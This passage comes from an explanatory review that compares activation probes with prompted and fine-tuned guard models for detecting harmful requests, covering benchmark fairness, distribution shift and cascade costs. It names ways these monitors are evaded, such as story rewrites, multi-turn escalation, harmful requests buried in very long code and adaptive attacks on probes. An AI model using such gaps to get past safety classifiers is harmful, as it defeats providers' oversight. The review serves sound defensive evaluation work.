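The second sum lets the probe respond to two activations occurring together, even when neither means much alone. The team trained these probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 labelled texts with many adversarial prompts, using four open models of up to 30 billion parameters. On some models and for particular categories of harm, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe. These are the largest gains in the study. All the probes used mean activations, which already put a linear probe at a disadvantage on long inputs.

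An average score can also hide large differences in what each method detects. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares an activation-based classifier with several guards on 105,000 samples. One guard, abbreviated LG and presumably Llama Guard, had a false positive rate of 3.0%, close to the probe's 3.7%. The guard detected 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while the probe detected 64.7% of plainly harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks. In a test with equal numbers of both, their detection rates would be nearly the same, at 63% for the guard and 62% for the probe. The guard is the better choice for a provider worried about plainly harmful requests, but the probe is better if the host model already refuses those.

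### Are the comparisons fair?

Probes often have the advantage of being trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on the training portions of the seven benchmarks they tested it on, but used the guard models as released. The benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful, and SIREN could learn these differences. SIREN still outperformed the guard models on a benchmark it had not seen, made up of other models' written reasoning. Khatri and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset, which gave their probes the same advantage, but they did not test them on an unseen dataset.

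A study of a related task indicates how large this advantage can be. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers can tell if a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their probe's weights are the mean activation vector of the compliant cases minus that of the violations. With training pairs from the test's own source, the probe had an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.908 for Qwen3Guard and 0.875 for WildGuard. When it was trained only on other sources, its AUROC on the same benchmark fell to 0.783, well below both classifiers. The two experiments followed slightly different procedures, but that can hardly explain a drop of 0.17.

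Researchers can also understate a guard model's accuracy by accident. Most guards, like Llama Guard, judge requests and answers in separate modes. In an early draft, Sadhu and colleagues used the request mode for their cases, but they later found that the answer mode worked better. Using the request mode had lowered WildGuard's AUROC by 0.09 and Llama Guard 3's by 0.06. These drops are as large as many published gaps between probes and guards. Running a guard on a kind of text it wasn't designed for can also lower its accuracy.

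The comparison between McKenzie and colleagues' probe and their fine-tuned models is fairer, because both learned from the same synthetic data. But they then gave real examples only to the probe, and they list this among the study's limitations. The result shows that a few examples can make a probe perform better than a prompted model. It doesn't show that the probe would still perform better if the developer used the same examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, which was already slightly better without them.

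The comparisons are also uneven in model size. In all three main studies, the probe reads a large host model, while most of the competing classifiers are much smaller. This is the right comparison for a provider, which runs the host anyway and wants to know how much accuracy a given amount of extra compute adds. It is less informative about which method makes better use of the same network. McKenzie and colleagues provide some evidence on this by reporting the mean AUROC for probes on three hosts, which can be compared with the scores of the same models when prompted.

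| Host model | Probe | Same model, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 |

Each prompted Llama model has two different reported scores. The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama beats its own probe by either score, and prompted Gemma also beats its own probe. Whether the smallest model does depends on which of its scores is correct. The probe improves little with larger models, scoring almost the same on 27 billion parameters as on 70 billion. Prompting improves more, so providers with larger models may give up more accuracy by using a probe.

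The small classifiers in the Claude 3 study may have been less accurate than small classifiers can be. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that developers could train them on far more data or to imitate a larger model. Either change could make a 2% classifier more accurate than the probe.

Language models wrote many of the labels. In the high-stakes study, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a classifier could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's labelling patterns. Only the probes and fine-tuned models could learn those patterns from the training set, yet the largest prompted models still scored highest. To check the labels, team members rated 20 conversations from each dataset. They agreed with GPT-4o in 87% of cases and with each other in 78%, which suggests that GPT-4o's labels are reasonable but that people differ on what counts as high-stakes. For Aya Redteaming,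 a multilingual set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, two people agreed only 58% of the time.

Wrong labels distort the results most at low false positive rates. Suppose 2% of the conversations labelled low-stakes are actually high-stakes. A perfect classifier would give them high scores, and the test would count them all as false positives. To reach a 1% FPR, the researchers would have to raise the threshold until half of these conversations fell below it, and many correctly labelled high-stakes conversations would fall below it too. The 43% and 55% may therefore both be too low. However, McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, which could make both figures too high for real traffic, where such conversations are common.

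The equal split between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations does not affect the TPR, FPR or AUROC, because the TPR depends only on the positive cases and the FPR only on the negative ones. But several of the test sets contain too few negative cases to measure a low FPR precisely. MTS Dialog, a set of conversations between doctors and patients, has 86 test conversations, of which 43 are low-stakes, so a single false flag means an FPR of 2.3%. The mental health dataset has 270 low-stakes posts, so an FPR limit of 1% allows two false flags, and one unusual post can shift the threshold noticeably.

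Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the proportion of harmful cases in the test data, because precision does. Khatri and colleagues' probe had a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 81.4% on AEGIS 2.0. If half of the test cases were harmful, those figures imply that the probe flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, it would catch 81 of the 100 and flag about 135,000 harmless requests. Guard models with similar F1 scores would have much the same problem. A lead of a few points in F1 on these benchmarks is therefore almost no evidence of which classifier is better at the thresholds a provider could use.

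AUROC is also a poor guide to accuracy at those thresholds, because FPRs below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, for example, has a higher AUROC than the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but the language model has a higher true-positive rate at an FPR of 1%. The two Anthropic studies deserve more weight here because both compared classifiers at low FPRs.

Some benchmarks are also so easy that even poor classifiers do well on them. Sadhu and colleagues trained a model that only counts words and ignores the rule, and it solved four of seven public benchmarks for rule compliance. McKenzie and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their data and found that a word-counting classifier did much worse than their probe, so the probe must have used more than the presence of words like "emergency" or "crisis".

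The Anthropic tests have a different weakness, which is that nobody was trying to fool the probe. The attackers in the Claude 3 study were targeting Claude 3.5 models protected by language-model classifiers and did not know that a probe would later judge their prompts. Successful prompts had therefore already got past a language-model classifier, or at least past its designers' expectations, while no probe had filtered them. This may make the probe look stronger than it would against people who could test their attacks on it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be the weaker method under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

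## Does the accuracy hold when traffic differs from the training data?

Both kinds of classifier often lose accuracy on text that differs from the examples their developers used to build them, a difference called distribution shift. Providers can't avoid it, because people keep sending longer prompts, new kinds of requests and jailbreaks that didn't exist when the developers collected the training data. A probe can lose nearly all of its accuracy, depending on the training data and how the probe combines its token scores. Prompted language models handle some shifts better than probes do and others worse.

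### Leaving out whole datasets

Most studies train a classifier on part of each dataset and test it on the rest, so the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which a linear probe trains on 16 of 17 public datasets and classifies examples from the remaining one. The datasets contain jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, ordinary prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output that the model reads for a user. The table shows the AUROC for each test.

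| Host model | Familiar datasets | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the probe ranks 8.8% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. The figures for left-out datasets pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ, which could exaggerate the fall. Accuracy on single datasets also fell, but by very different amounts. It dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

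The likely cause is that a probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless text. One consists of harmless emails from the company Enron, so a probe can classify them all correctly by recognising office emails, without learning anything about harm. Such shortcuts are easy to learn from the activations, since a linear classifier trained on them identified a prompt's source dataset correctly 89% of the time.

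Accuracy on unfamiliar attacks also depends on the host model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B that had not trained on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in tool outputs, still caught 98.9% of its attacks, but probes on Qwen3.5-2B caught none. A provider that changes host models therefore can't assume that a retrained probe will handle unfamiliar attacks as well as the old one did.

Even leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test when a similar one stays in the training data. The collection has two sets of plainly harmful requests. The probe caught about 70% of these requests when one set at a time was left out of training, but only 45% when both were left out.

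Seven standard remedies for distribution shift changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The least successful remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Those directions apparently also carry some information about harm, so removing them made the probe less accurate.

David and Fomin, who also left whole datasets out of training, had more success with the suffix described in the previous section, which asks the host model to classify the text. The suffix helped most where the plain probe was weakest. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it raised the AUROC of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.81 to 0.91. On Gemma 4 12B, harmful prompts from different sources pointed in rather different directions in activation space, and the suffix brought these directions closer together. The wording needs testing, however, because an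 instruction merely to read the message carefully helped on HarmBench but lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63 on a set of attempts to extract a password.

### What a probe may learn instead of harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortcuts directly. They trained probes on the last token's activations in the final layer to distinguish one set of harmful questions from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same two sources, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, depending on the host model and the training set. Larger host models did no better than small ones.

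The team then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions so that they no longer matched the originals' form, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark with questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

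These experiments show what a probe learns from a poor training set. Most of the harmful questions had a form that was rare among the ordinary instructions, so the probes could mostly separate the two by form alone. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, which confirms that the task was easy to solve without understanding harm. A provider would normally train on many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as Anthropic and Google did. Wang and colleagues also didn't test a language-model classifier on the same data, so their results don't show that one would have done better.

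*When Benchmarks Lie* does include such a comparison, and the language-model classifiers it tested were just as uneven. The guard model described earlier missed most jailbreaks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, used as a prompted classifier, depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. One prompt caught 11% of prompt injections with an FPR of 1.4%, and another caught 93% with an FPR of 18.9%. The best usable prompt caught 46% at an FPR of 3.5%, while a probe on the same model caught 68% at about the same FPR. Two small text classifiers built to detect prompt injections also did badly on other kinds of prompts. One missed every plainly harmful request, and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

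A fairer test would compare the probe with a language model fine-tuned on the same datasets, because that model could learn the same shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* doesn't include this test. The closest is McKenzie and colleagues' comparison on high-stakes conversations, in which the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than the probe.

### Google's tests on cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues tested probes against several shifts in traffic that a provider would meet. Their probes used activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect whether a user was asking for help with a cyberattack. For comparison, the team prompted three Gemini 2.5 models to classify the same inputs. From smallest to largest, these were Flash Lite, Flash and Pro.

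Cyber misuse is hard to classify because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. A security engineer may ask how a famous break-in worked or where some code is weak, and an attacker may ask almost the same thing. Such requests also resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common, and a classifier that reacts to technical vocabulary would flag many of those questions too.

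The researchers used nine test sets, four harmless and five harmful.

| Test set | Contents | Similar examples in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Harmless coding requests | Yes, from a different Google product |
| Security questions | Harmless requests that resemble attacks | Yes |
| Security conversations | Synthetic conversations that seem to lead towards an attack but never do | Yes |
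| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests surrounded by public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests chosen and labelled by security experts | Yes |
| Attack conversations | Synthetic conversations that begin innocently and become malicious | Yes, but only 41 |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, after or within public code | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered by published jailbreak methods | No |
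| Narrative rewrites | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into a story | No |

Rewriting an attack as a story could have made it harmless, so a language model checked that the host's answers to the narrative rewrites were still harmful.

The next table gives the error rates in percent. An error is a false flag in the first four sets and a missed attack in the other five. The "selected probe" is the design the researchers chose for further experiments. The last column shows results for a linear probe that averages its token scores.

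| Test set | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro | Selected probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Security questions | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Security conversations | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Short attacks | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Attack conversations | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
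| Long attacks | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 99.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 70.5 |
| Narrative rewrites | 41.8 | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 47.6 |

On short attacks, which resemble the training data, the selected probe and Flash missed the same share. They differed much more on unfamiliar data. The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash did, most of which alter a request mechanically, for example by adding a string of characters. But it missed twice as many of the narrative rewrites as Flash and nearly twice as many of the attack conversations. In both, the harmful purpose emerges from a longer passage, which may make it harder for a small classifier to recognise. The probe probably also missed more attack conversations because the training set contained few of them.

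None of the classifiers was close to reliable on the narrative rewrites. Even Flash missed one in five, although the rewrites were made without feedback from failed attempts. The team also tried giving an attacking model up to ten turns with feedback on its earlier attempts. Ten independent first attempts worked better, so they used single attempts in the main test. They say their probes do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

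### Why long inputs defeat an average

The mean linear probe missed 99.1% of long attacks. This is the dilution problem described earlier, on a much larger scale. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average, so even a very high score for those tokens would have almost no effect on the result.

A probe with an attention-weighted average should cope with long prompts by giving the harmful tokens more weight, but the one that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts still missed 87.9% of attacks in long ones. Harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones if there are enough of them, even when each has little weight. For example, if each of 100 harmful tokens gets 150 times as much weight as a harmless one, together they have 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 2,000 tokens but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000. In the published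 results, the probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and failed by missing attacks, although Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long inputs as raising too many false alarms.

An attention probe that also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks. Including long prompts increased the training cost 22-fold, so the researchers also designed probes that train only on short prompts.

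Their designs replace the average over the whole prompt with a maximum. Each activation vector first passes through a small neural network, which turns the vector for token j into a shorter vector yⱼ. The probe has several "heads", each with its own learned vector v that scores a token for some sign of harm. In the design called MultiMax, each head keeps only its highest token score, and the probe adds these up:

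MultiMax score = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

Here H is the number of heads, and each maximum is over all tokens in the prompt. Adding harmless text cannot lower this score as long as the activations of the harmful tokens stay the same.

The selected probe is a compromise between a maximum and an average. It takes attention-weighted averages over a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest average. For one head, with a second learned vector q that sets the weights, the calculation is

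sⱼ = v·yⱼ and αⱼ = e^(q·yⱼ)

window score at t = (αₜ₋₉·sₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ·sₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

final score = the highest window score

Harmless text outside the window does not affect the average within it. The selected probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, about half as many as Flash, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but the published percentages fit a total of 231, of which the probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14. The researchers removed most of the original prompts for sharing requests with the training data, which probably explains the smaller total.

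Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, missed 55.4% of long attacks even though it doesn't average token scores. A language-model classifier still has to find the harmful request in the same large amount of code. A provider that chose a small language model as a cheap substitute for a probe could therefore get worse results on very long prompts.

### The price of taking a maximum

When a probe uses the maximum token score, one mistaken high score can flag the whole prompt, and a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to make that mistake. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. Real token scores aren't independent, but the effect is clear in the results.

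| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, short training only | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe (windows) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Trained with windows, MultiMax in use | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Linear with exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, with MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
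| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The researchers set each threshold using short prompts, so it didn't account for the higher scores of long harmless prompts. A provider with examples of long harmless traffic could use a separate threshold for long inputs, or raise the existing threshold, but raising it would miss more attacks. Averaging scores over a ten-token window reduces the problem without either change, because one odd token can rarely raise the average much unless it has most of the weight.

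Anthropic uses the moving-average method in the table, which did badly here and also flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's probes, because they read every layer of the host model, while the ones tested here read a single layer. Kramár and colleagues also tuned their training procedure for much larger probes. In a separate test on 12 public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary linear classifier from earlier work. Better training would probably have improved both linear probes in the table.

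On those public datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design. It is weak only on inputs much longer than its training examples. A provider that limits prompts to a few thousand tokens may therefore gain little from windows or maxima.

AlphaEvolve, the automated search described earlier, also found designs that take a maximum over tokens. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. This is a less clean test of generalisation, because the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep. All the long attacks were also artificial, with one complete harmful request inserted at one of three places. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the design would detect an attacker who spreads a task across many files, where no short passage would look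 harmful.

### Does the best probe beat the language models?

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates into one weighted score, where lower is better. They gave false flags on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false flags on security questions and conversations a weight of 2. They write that a probe trained with windows and run with MultiMax outperforms all the language models, but in their results it scored 2.50%, worse than Flash at 2.04% and Pro at 2.21%. The selected probe scored 2.64%.

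The scores also don't follow from the formula in the paper, which multiplies the error rate on each test set by its weight. They follow if the researchers first averaged the error rates within each of three groups and then applied the weights to the averages. Flash missed an average of 11.5% across the five attack sets. Its false flags averaged 16.9% on the two security sets and 0.5% on the two ordinary ones, so its score is

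(5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 50 × 0.5) / (5 + 2 + 50) = 2.04

The same is true of the other published scores. Averaging over five attack sets but only two ordinary sets gives missed attacks less weight. The false flag rate on one ordinary set counts 25 times as much as the miss rate on one attack set, not the ten times that the printed formula implies.

The researchers also report scores with missed attacks weighted 1 instead of 5 and the probes' thresholds chosen again for that weight. The next table compares the rankings. Its middle column uses the formula as printed, with the published error rates and no new thresholds.

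| Classifier | Published score, misses weighted 5 | Printed formula, misses weighted 5 | Published score, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 1.32% |
| Pro | 2.21% | 4.2% | 0.94% |
| Trained with windows, MultiMax in use | 2.50% | 3.6% | 0.95% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 4.2% | 0.88% |
| Windows with 20 heads | 2.74% | 4.8% | 0.87% |
| Attention, short training only | 3.53% | 7.3% | 0.94% |

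Flash has the best score in the first two columns and the worst in the last. Pro comes second in the first column and ties for third in the other two, behind two probes in the last. Whether probes beat language models therefore depends mainly on how much weight a provider gives to a missed attack. With its stricter thresholds, the selected probe ties with Flash when misses have a weight of about 2.4. The probe is better for a provider that would let through more than about 21 additional percentage points of attacks to avoid one percentage point of false flags on ordinary traffic. Flash is better for a provider that gives missed attacks more weight than that, if cost doesn't matter.

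Weighting false flags this heavily is defensible when harmful requests are rare. A false flag rate of 0.7% on ordinary prompts means about 7,000 harmless requests flagged per million. The stricter threshold reduces this to about 2,100 but raises the selected probe's average miss rate from 17% to 29%. A classifier can also have a low weighted score and still miss most attacks of one kind. The plain attention probe ties with Pro in the last column even though it misses 92% of long attacks at the stricter threshold.

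The probes improve in the last column partly because a developer can move a probe's threshold to suit new priorities. The prompted Gemini models gave only a verdict, so their error rates stayed the same. The researchers tried eight other prompts, which traded missed attacks against false flags, but none reduced both compared with the original. If the Gemini models had given graded scores, like those McKenzie and colleagues took from their prompted models, a developer could have adjusted their thresholds too.

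### How certain is the ranking?

The differences at the top of the ranking are small compared with the uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of their error bars overlap, so readers should treat the order with caution. For the language models, the bars reflect the limited number of test examples. The paper's formula gives a margin of about ±0.35 percentage points for Flash, if the test-set sizes inferred from the percentages are correct. Over half of that uncertainty comes from the long ordinary prompts, where Flash wrongly flagged 6 of 812.

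The probes' error bars measure how much the result would change if the team repeated its training and selection with 100 new random starting points. They leave out the uncertainty from the limited test sets, which also affects the probes. Comparing the two kinds of error bar therefore understates how uncertain the gap is. The evidence that windows and maxima improve on the older probe designs is much stronger. In repeated resampling of the training runs, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe over 99% of the time and both linear probes every time, but it beat the best AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time.

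It is also hard to choose in advance a probe that will handle a shift well. Of 100 attention probes trained only on short prompts from different random starting points, the one that did best on validation data scored 3.5% on the test sets. Another scored 1.8%, better than Flash, but the researchers could identify it only from the test results because the validation data contained mostly familiar kinds of prompts. A provider that collects even a modest number of long prompts, conversations and recent jailbreaks for validation might therefore choose a much better probe without changing its design or training data.

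## What is gained by sending some cases on to a larger classifier?

A provider can run a probe on all traffic and send only selected cases to a language-model classifier. Engineers call this system a cascade, and the share of traffic that reaches the larger classifier is its escalation rate. A cascade uses far less compute than running the larger classifier on everything, and in several published tests it was also more accurate than the larger classifier alone.

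Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 used a cascade to detect objects in images. A first stage that needed little computation quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples, so only the ambiguous ones needed heavier computation. The approach suits detecting harmful requests because almost all traffic is harmless, and much of it is obviously so.

### One threshold or two

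In the simplest design, the probe scores every conversation and the system treats those below a single threshold as harmless. The larger classifier makes the final decision on the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this design with several kinds of first stage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used it in a cascade at Anthropic, with a small language model in place of the probe. They set the threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's test data, and about 10% of all traffic then scored above it.

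Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so there are three possible outcomes:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the case as harmless.
- If the score is between the thresholds, a language model decides.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the case as harmful without a second check.

The upper threshold saves little compute when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and the probe escalates 50,000. Even if the probe could settle all 100 harmful requests by itself, the larger classifier would still process 49,900. The upper threshold matters more for accuracy. A one-threshold cascade flags a request only if both classifiers flag it, so it can't catch an attack that the larger classifier would miss. With an upper threshold, the probe can flag that attack by itself, but it can also flag a harmless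 request that the larger classifier would have cleared.

The first stage can screen for topic instead of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI in which a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a more expensive classifier then judges the ones that are. Such a filter presumably sends on many harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework.

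### What a cascade costs

Every case goes through the first stage, and a share f of them also goes through the second. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per case, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate f from harmless examples alone, because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. The formula also assumes that escalated cases are about as long as the others.

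According to Anthropic's published figures, the smaller model in its cascade of two language models cost about a third as much as the larger, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later replaced the smaller model with a probe, which sent about 5.5% of cases on to the Haiku classifier. The table sets the cost of the Haiku classifier at 1 per case.

| First stage | c₁ | f | Total cost | First stage's share of the cost |
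|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Smaller language model | 0.333 | 10% | 0.433 | 77% |
| Probe | About 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | About 0% |

The paper gives the same 77% for the smaller model's share. It also reports that the cascade without a probe cost about 8 times as much as the one with a probe, and the formula gives 0.433 / 0.055 = 7.9.

The formula fits less well when Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier is the baseline. The updated Haiku classifier alone cost about a third as much as the earlier one, so the two cascades should have cost about 7 and 55 times less, but the published figures are 5.4 and roughly 40. Both predicted savings are too high by a factor of about 1.3. The simplest explanation is that the updated classifier cut costs by a factor closer to 2.3 than to 3.

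A probe made such a difference because the smaller model had accounted for a large share of the cost. A first stage that costs a third as much as the second can reduce the total cost by at most a factor of 3, even if it escalates nothing. A probe costs so little that the reduction is close to a factor of 1/f, where f is the escalation rate. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the cascade is therefore about 18 times cheaper than running the Haiku classifier on everything.

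The saving depends on how often the traffic triggers escalation. If the escalation rate rose from 5.5% to 20%, the cascade would be only 5 times cheaper than running the larger classifier on every request. Anthropic's probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than its language-model classifiers do, so a service with many scientific users would probably escalate more cases and save less.

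A more accurate first stage can be worth its extra cost, but only if the budget is large enough. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several first stages, using a fine-tuned copy of XL, the host model, as the second stage. Suppose the whole cascade can cost at most 5% as much as running that copy on every prompt. By the team's illustrative figures, the moving-average probe costs 0.1%, leaving enough to escalate 4.9% of prompts. The classifier with one retrained layer costs 4.25%, so only 0.75% of prompts could be escalated. With a 10% budget, the cascade could escalate 9.9% of prompts with the probe or 5.75% with the classifier.

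The moving-average probe was the best first stage at budgets below 5%, but the retrained layer generally did better at higher budgets because it is more accurate. Both outperformed the smaller language models as first stages at every budget, and their advantage was largest at low budgets.

### Measured savings

Four studies have measured how much a cascade saves compared with running its second stage on everything.

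| Study | First stage | Second stage | Escalation rate | Saving | Accuracy compared with the second stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Moving-average probe or one retrained layer | Fine-tuned copy of the host model | Under 10% | Over 10 times | About the same |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Attention-weighted probe | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | About 2.5 times | The same |
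| Kramár and colleagues | Probe with ten-token windows | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 2% | About 50 times | Better, but within the margin of error |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Probe on all layers | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 1% | 100 times | Better |

The escalation rates in the first, third and fourth rows follow from the savings and the cost formula.

Even with the tenfold saving in the first row, the cascade can add as much as 10% to the compute needed to read each prompt, because a classifier as large as the host model would double it. M, the medium-sized classifier in the same study, adds slightly less (9%), but the cascade is about as accurate as the fine-tuned XL.

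McKenzie and colleagues report that cascades cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3 for several language models. In the table's example, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B processed only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the cascade had the same mean AUROC as the language model alone. With the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest classifier in the study, the cascade came close to matching the language model's accuracy at a fraction of the cost.

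These savings are smaller partly because the researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, so the second stage has to rescore cases throughout the ranking to improve that score. The test sets also contained far more high-stakes conversations than real traffic, where a probe should clear a larger share of cases by itself.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade costing about one fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. A more expensive cascade had the lowest error of all. They describe it as sending 8% of cases to Flash but give a figure of about 3% in an appendix, and they don't explain the difference. This cascade would cost about one twelfth as much as Flash alone at 8%, and about one thirty-third as much at 3%.

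The choice of cases matters much more than their number. With the weighted errors given earlier for the probe and Flash, sending a random 8% of cases to Flash would have given an expected error of

0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%

which is hardly better than the probe alone. The cascade's error was below 2.04%, so the improvement must come from sending Flash the cases where the probe was uncertain.

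The cascade's large saving is much more certain than its small gain in accuracy over Flash, for which the evidence is weak. Most of the error bars overlap. The researchers also plotted the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is not a problem because they varied only one parameter, but the lowest point on such a curve will usually look slightly better than it would on new data.

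Cascades with Flash as the second stage had a lower error than cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. This ranking may depend on how heavily missed attacks are weighted, since Pro alone did better than Flash alone when they counted for less.

The hundredfold saving in the last row was measured on stored attacks that people had written against other systems. The production cascade escalated about 5.5% of traffic, compared with 1% in that test, so its saving by the same measure was about eighteenfold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have chosen a lower threshold for production to let fewer attacks through, or real traffic may contain more borderline cases than their test data.

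### Why a cascade can be more accurate than its larger classifier

Putting a weaker classifier in front of a stronger one can improve the result if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the larger classifier alone catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and the probe sends on 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones.

If the two classifiers' false flags are unrelated, the probe prevents 95% of the larger classifier's false flags. The cascade's FPR is then 5% of 0.5%, or 0.025%. Its TPR falls by at most two percentage points, from 80% to 78%. If the provider then lowers the larger classifier's threshold until the cascade's FPR is back at 0.5%, the cascade may well catch more than 80% of harmful requests.

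If both classifiers mistake the same harmless requests for harmful ones, the probe escalates every request that the larger classifier would wrongly flag. The FPR stays at 0.5%, and the TPR can only stay the same or fall. The cascade still saves compute but doesn't improve accuracy.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their cascades were often slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned XL alone. They attribute this to the first stage, which, with a low enough threshold, screens out many more of XL's false positives than of its true positives. They did not average the two scores, so the improvement must have come from the screening.

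McKenzie and colleagues found the same kind of benefit with weak language models. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B was less accurate than the probe, yet combining the two worked better than either alone, because Gemma correctly classified some cases that the probe got wrong. In Google's test, sending cases to Flash beyond the best point increased the error, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on those extra cases, at least by the paper's weighted measure.

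Google's probe was also better than Flash on known jailbreaks and worse on attacks rewritten as stories, so a provider that expects both kinds of attack has a reason to use both classifiers.

### Averaging the two scores

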